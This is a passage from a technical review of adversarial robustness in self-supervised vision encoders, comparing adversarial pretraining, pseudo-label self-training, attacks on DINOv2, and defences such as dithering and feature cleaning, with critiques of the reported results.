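The extra robustness also takes a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues report that pretraining took about 105 hours for AdvCL and 35 for ACL, compared with 4 hours for supervised adversarial training. Training the final classifier took about two minutes with a frozen encoder and nearly an hour with full adversarial training. AdvCL therefore suits cases where one organisation pretrains an encoder that many others use.

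Someone with a single task might do better to use those 105 hours to train a larger network. Longer supervised training would probably not help, because of overfitting.

### Robustness from few labels

A pretraining method could reduce the need for labels even if it doesn't help when every image has one. Gowal and colleagues designed BYORL, an adversarial version of BYOL, for this purpose. Like BYOL, it uses no negative pairs, so it isn't strictly instance discrimination.

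As in BYOL, the main network predicts, from one random version v of an image, the features z′ that its slowly changing copy gives another version. With q(v) for this prediction, the attacker looks for

δ* = argmin over permitted δ of cos( q(v + δ), z′ ),

and training then raises the same cosine similarity for the attacked version. The network never learns from the clean version of v directly. Gowal and colleagues considered also requiring the predictions for the clean and attacked versions to agree, but this made collapse more likely, since a collapsed network is perfectly robust to attack.

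The attack used in training has to be strong. With 5 PGD steps, the network reached 85.26% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 1.05% robust accuracy at 8/255. With 10 steps, robust accuracy was 37.88%, and with 40 it was 43.41%. Training against the weak attack led the network to mask its gradients. Gowal and colleagues therefore used 40 steps, compared with the 10 that Hendrycks and colleagues needed for supervised training.

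After pretraining, the encoder was frozen and a linear classifier was trained on a share of the labels. The ImageNet results are for attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, using two versions of PGD from AutoAttack.

| Share of ImageNet labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.14% | 45.44% |
| 10% | 62.39% | 41.58% |
| 1% | 47.07% | 31.57% |

BYORL keeps about 70% of its robust accuracy with a hundredth of the labels. On CIFAR-10, it reached 65.43% accuracy with 500 labels under strong attacks with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5. The best published result at the time was 69.24%, from a network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. Using more than 2,500 labels did not improve BYORL further.

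Gowal and colleagues also pretrained on 500,000 additional images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. With these, 500 labels gave 75.50%, and all the labels gave 77.61%. However, an earlier team had selected the extra images with a classifier that recognises the CIFAR-10 classes, taking 50,000 for each class. That classifier must have learned from labels, so the 75.50%, unlike the 65.43%, depends indirectly on more than 500 of them.

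### Pseudo-labels without a pretext task

The team that selected those images had used them without any pretext task, meaning a task such as rotation prediction or instance discrimination that supplies its own answers. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
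2. Use it to give each unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on all the images with TRADES, as if the pseudo-labels were real.

They reason that robustness requires predictions to stay the same near each image, which can be checked without the true label. They prove that this works in a simple model with two classes. Each image x has d values and equals y·μ plus random noise, where y is +1 or −1 and μ is a fixed pattern. To learn a linear classifier, one can average y·x over the training images, which gives μ plus some leftover noise.

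A rough estimate of μ is enough to classify clean images. An attacker, however, can exploit the leftover noise in every weight, and with many inputs these small contributions add up. A robust classifier therefore needs more images to average the noise away. If n₀ images are enough for fair clean accuracy, robustness at a budget of ε takes roughly

n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀)

images, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.25 and a million times as many inputs as images, that is about 60 times as many.

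Most of these images don't need true labels. If the pseudo-labels are right 70% of the time, the correct ones contribute 0.7μ to the average and the wrong ones −0.3μ. The total, 0.4μ, still points in the right direction, and adding more images reduces the noise. Real mistakes are more harmful because a classifier tends to mislabel the same kinds of image, and the new network can learn those errors.

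With 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training with the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness. Using a fifth of the extra images gave about half of the gain.

They measured the value of true labels on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that includes extra labelled images. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so pseudo-labels gave about 96% of the improvement. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found almost the same on CIFAR-10. When they started with 4,000 labelled images, adding unlabelled images gave over 95% of the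 improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given.

### Whether the gain comes from the task or the data

Carmon and colleagues gained about seven points from extra images without a pretext task, so when a method uses both, we can't credit the task with the whole gain. Gowal and colleagues report that BYORL's widest network reached 43.19% robust accuracy at 8/255 when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Their best result at 8/255 is 52.75%, apparently from the same network trained with the 500,000 extra images, which is a gain of over nine points with no change to the task.

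The amount of data made less difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Raising the number of pretraining images from 30,000 to 150,000 increased accuracy after full adversarial training only from 49.64% to 50.61%. They used the extra images only in pretraining. It may be better to include them in the final adversarial training, as robust self-training does.

Extra data cannot explain every benefit of self-supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues used no additional images, and neither did RoCL or ACL in the comparison by Fan and colleagues. These methods improved on plain supervised adversarial training by about 1.7 to 5.6 points. Those gains are smaller than the gain from half a million extra images, and the largest fell to 1.22 points when measured against TRADES.

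Gowal and colleagues made the fairest comparison between a pretext task and pseudo-labels because they used the same images and network designs for both. At 8/255, pseudo-labels were a few points better when most of the labels were available. With few labels, BYORL, the pretext method, was up to twice as accurate, and with 1% of the labels it matched or beat pseudo-labels based on 10% to 20%. This suggests that the pretext task is useful mainly when labels are scarce.

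Even this advantage may not require robust pretraining. The classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels was trained only on the few labelled images, so many of its labels must have been wrong. A linear probe trained with 500 labels on top of an ordinary self-supervised encoder would probably produce much more accurate pseudo-labels, and one could then adversarially train a new network on them. DeACL is similar, but its targets are features from an ordinary SimCLR encoder. If better pseudo-labels closed the gap, self-supervision would be helping to identify which images belong together, and the robustness would come from the later adversarial training.

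The comparison did not hold computation fixed either. BYORL needs 1,000 epochs with 40 attack steps per update, and a fair test would give the pseudo-label method the same amount of computation for a larger network or more images. It would also select every network by robust accuracy on held-out images, so that overfitting does not weaken the baseline.

These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and the gains from pretraining may not carry over to the strongest current training methods. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was trained on 600 times as many extra images as Carmon and colleagues added. Pretraining may matter less when the final training uses that much data.

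## Whether larger self-supervised encoders are harder to attack

Most of the encoders compared so far are ResNets with 25 million parameters or fewer, trained on ImageNet or CIFAR. Many applications now use much larger vision transformers, trained on many more images.

Scale could help by placing images further from the class boundaries, or hurt by stretching small changes in the pixels more.

### What DINOv2 keeps of instance discrimination

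Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, describe the family of Meta encoders on which most of this evidence rests. DINOv2 keeps DINO's student and teacher, which receive different crops of the same image. Both output probabilities over a set of prototypes, and training lowers

−Σ p_teacher · log p_student,

so that the student's output approaches the teacher's. Making different versions of one image agree is the part of instance discrimination that survives. As in DINOv3, the student also predicts the teacher's output for hidden patches.

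DINOv2 has no negative pairs, but it does push some images apart. A further term, called KoLeo, is

−(1/n) Σ log dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the distance from the features of image i to those of the nearest other image in a batch of n. The push grows as 1/dᵢ, so it is ten times as strong at a distance of 0.1 as at 1. The nearest image will often show the same kind of object, so something like the false-negative problem could arise here too, though with only one neighbour per image.

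Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion images from the web and kept those whose features were close to images in established collections such as ImageNet, typically the four nearest neighbours of each image in those collections. This gave 142 million training images in all. The largest encoder has 1.1 billion parameters and serves as the teacher for the smaller ones. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) notes that the smaller encoders learn from it without hidden patches.

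### Attacking the encoder alone

An attacker who doesn't know what an encoder is for can still attack it by pushing an image's features as far as possible from where they started:

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

This attack needs no labels and no access to the classifier. If it succeeds, any task that relies on the encoder's features can fail. The search has to start from a randomly altered image, because at the original image the feature distance is zero and the gradient gives no usable direction.

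Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, compared this encoder attack with attacks on the downstream task. They put a linear layer on each frozen encoder to classify images, segment them or estimate each pixel's depth, and ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Each table cell gives the results on clean images, under the encoder attack and under the task attack, in that order. Higher is better except for depth error. ViT-S and ViT-B are small and medium-sized transformers, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

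| Encoder | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Pascal VOC overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-S/14 | 94% / 1% / 0% | 0.83 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.49 / 1.54 / 2.60 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 98% / 4% / 0% | 0.83 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 1.29 / 2.74 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 94% / 1% / 0% | 0.56 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 1.28 / 1.79 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16, with DeACL | 91% / 73% / 2% | 0.51 / 0.30 / 0.02 | 0.68 / 0.92 / 1.71 |

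The encoder attack is about as damaging as the task attacks for classification and segmentation, and less damaging for depth. It targeted the features of the whole image for classification and the features of the patches for the other two tasks, so the benchmark doesn't show that a single perturbation breaks all three tasks at once.

On STL-10, the larger DINOv2 encoder kept 20% accuracy under the encoder attack, compared with 6% for the smaller one. But both scored zero under the task attack, so the larger encoder's slight advantage probably reflects a weakness of the encoder attack.

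The last row shows a more serious case of the same problem. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned DINO on ImageNet with DeACL, which trains a second encoder to reproduce a frozen encoder's features under attack. The resulting model kept 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the encoder attack but only 2% under the task attack, so the encoder attack alone would make it look robust. Accuracy depends less on how far the features move than on whether they cross a decision boundary, and an attacker who knows the task can aim for that.

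Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute DeACL's failure to a mismatch between the images used for fine-tuning and for testing. As evidence, they note that accuracy under the task attack rose from 0% to 23% on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. The perturbation budget probably contributed too, since they fine-tuned at 4/255 and tested at 8/255.

The benchmark contains no encoder trained by instance discrimination proper. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried SimCLR, but its features were too poor for segmentation and depth estimation.

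The same weakness affects systems that use images to choose actions. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites an earlier test of OpenVLA, a robot-control model that uses DINOv2 and a second encoder. In that test, PGD at 16/255 reduced the model's success rate on a set of robot tasks from over 95% to under 5%.

### Dithering the image first

Retraining a large encoder against attacks takes a lot of computation, so some researchers try to clean the image before it reaches the encoder. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. It rounds each pixel's colour values to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed. With three levels, every value becomes roughly 0, 128 or 255, but local averages stay close to the original, so the picture remains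 recognisable. A blur then smooths out the dots.

The table shows classification accuracy on Pascal VOC for DINOv2's ViT-S/14, with perturbations limited to 3/255. The SIA attack averages gradients over many randomly altered copies of the image so that the perturbation still works after such changes. The informed attacker also knows about the dithering.

| Protection | Clean | PGD | SIA | SIA, informed |
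|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| Blur only | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

With dithering and blur together, accuracy drops only about two points against the informed attacker, and Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence holds even in the worst case. This conclusion is doubtful because their informed attacker models the rounding but apparently not the blur. A blur is a fixed weighted average of nearby pixels, so it has an exact gradient, and PGD can attack the blur and encoder together from end to end. There is no obvious reason why the combination should keep 67% accuracy when the encoder alone keeps none.

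The informed attack's results are also suspicious. When the attacker always rounded to three levels, exactly as the defence does, accuracy was 89.9%, ten points higher than when the attacker ignored the defence. Knowing about the defence shouldn't make an attack weaker. Belousov and colleagues explain that constant rounding restricts the search too much, which amounts to saying that their substitute gradient works poorly. The results are good evidence that the defence works against attackers who don't know about it, but weak evidence that it works against those who do.

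Belousov and colleagues also tested PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. Its encoder, SigLIP, learned from captioned images, so it is not self-supervised in the sense used here. Attacking only the encoder with SIA reduced accuracy on open-ended questions from 77.1% to 32.7%, and three-level dithering raised it to 62.2%. On clean images, dithering lowered accuracy to 69.2%. They tried the informed attack only on DINOv2.

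### Finding defects by nearest neighbours

Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a detector that is close in spirit to the neighbour votes discussed earlier. It inspects manufactured products for defects, and all it needs is a frozen DINOv2 encoder and a few pictures of flawless items:

1. The encoder computes features for every patch of the flawless pictures, and the detector stores them.
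2. For a new picture, the detector measures the cosine distance from each patch to the closest stored patch.
3. The picture's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, which is about ten patches out of 1,024. A high score suggests a defect.

The closest stored patch can change abruptly during the attack, which makes the gradient too noisy to follow. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distance from a patch's features, much as AdvKnn did for votes, and ran PGD through that network. The attack raises the scores of flawless regions and lowers those of defective ones.

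Given four flawless pictures of each product, the undefended detector had an AUC of 97.5% on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of product photographs. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the AUC fell to 25.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack usually made flawless items look more defective than damaged ones. On two other collections, the AUC fell from 91.2% to 24.9% and from 78.7% to 32.1%.

Their defence does not change the encoder. It scores eight copies of the picture, seven of them shifted by up to seven pixels, and takes the median for each patch, because a perturbation tuned to the encoder's grid of patches loses some of its effect when the grid moves. A second small network learns from the flawless pictures to turn attacked features back into clean ones. This raised the AUC under attack on MVTec-AD to 76.2%, or 67.1% when the attacker took both parts of the defence into account. Results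 varied widely between products. With the defence on, the detector scored 99.9% on leather but only 24.1% on screws.

### Small, medium and large versions

Both studies compared three sizes of DINOv2. The first four rows below come from Belousov and colleagues and give a retrieval score for finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark. The last two come from Khan and Krawczyk, for MVTec-AD with the defence on. (Localisation measures how well the high-scoring patches cover each defect.)

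| Test | ViT-S, 21 million parameters | ViT-B, 86 million | ViT-L, 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, clean | 84.5% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Retrieval, SIA at 3/255 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Retrieval, dithered, clean | 77.1% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Retrieval, dithered, SIA at 3/255 | 72.0% | 82.8% | 88.9% |
| Defect detection, defended, PGD at 8/255 | 76.2% | 68.0% | 69.8% |
| Defect localisation, defended, PGD at 8/255 | 64.4% | 51.3% | 46.1% |

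At a perturbation size of 3/255, using a larger encoder gives no useful protection. Without a defence, an encoder with fourteen times as many parameters scores one percentage point higher on retrieval under attack. Under plain PGD, all three encoders score 0.46%.

When a defence is added, the two studies find opposite effects of encoder size. The largest encoder does best with dithering, partly because it handles dithered images better: dithering lowers its score on unattacked images by only 0.3 points, compared with 7.3 for the smallest. The attacker in this test did not account for the dithering, so the remaining gap may only show how well the perturbation survives dithering, rather than how sensitive each encoder is.

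In defect detection, the smallest encoder does best. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that small changes in the input are amplified as they pass through the additional layers of larger encoders. They did not measure this amplification, and it can't explain the whole pattern, because ViT-S and ViT-B both have twelve layers, and ViT-L, which has twenty-four, detects defects slightly better than ViT-B.

The gap has other possible explanations. Khan and Krawczyk mention earlier work that found ViT-S best for this task even without an attack, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with robustness. The network that cleans the features also grows with the encoder. For ViT-L it has about seven times as many weights as for ViT-S, but it is trained on the same four pictures. Comparing the undefended detectors would have revealed more about the encoders themselves.

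### DINOv3 and adversarial training at scale

I know of no published attack on DINOv3, though one may well exist. DINOv3 is trained much like DINOv2, so an ordinary DINOv3 encoder would probably also fail against perturbations of 8/255.

With ten attack steps per image, one pass of adversarial training through DINOv2's 142 million images would need 1.42 billion gradient computations for the attacks alone. That is more than the number needed for 200 epochs on ImageNet with five steps per image, and the largest DINOv2 network is over forty times the size of a ResNet-50. Following DeACL would take less computation, because only a small student would be trained against attacks, with the large encoder as a frozen teacher. This would be a natural extension of DINOv2, whose small encoders already learn from a larger one, but the result with the original DINO suggests that the student would need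 to be tested with task attacks.

Researchers have adversarially trained CLIP, a large encoder that uses a contrastive loss to match images with their captions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares three such versions inside the same vision-language model. Perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP succeeded against them less than 1% of the time, but those computed on one robust version succeeded against the other two 24% to 35% of the time. An attacker who can download one robust encoder may therefore not need access to the one in use.

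### Separating scale, data and objective

None of these experiments shows which of the three matters. The DINOv2 sizes come closest to isolating scale, since the small, medium and large encoders learned from the same teacher. But the attacks on the undefended encoders were so strong that all three sizes failed, just as all ResNet-50s fail at the standard budgets.

Depth error is more informative because attacks raise it instead of driving it to a floor of zero. Under the task attack, DINOv2's ViT-B had an error of 2.74 and DINO's had 1.79, although DINOv2 was more accurate on clean images. The two networks are about the same size, so the number of parameters isn't the reason. They differ in training images, training tasks and patch widths, any of which could explain the gap. The larger of the two DINOv2 models did slightly worse than the smaller one under the task attack and better under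 the encoder attack.

To isolate the effect of scale, someone could measure the smallest perturbation that changes the answer for each size of DINOv2 without any defence. To isolate the effect of data, they could attack encoders trained with the same method on different images. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* describes such a comparison of DINOv2's selected images, ImageNet-22k and unselected web images, but it concerns accuracy on clean pictures. The training objective is the hardest to isolate, because this would require a SimCLR or MoCo v3 encoder trained on the same 142 million images as DINOv2. DINOv3 could help isolate the effect of architecture, since Siméoni and colleagues trained both transformers and convolutional networks to imitate the same teacher.
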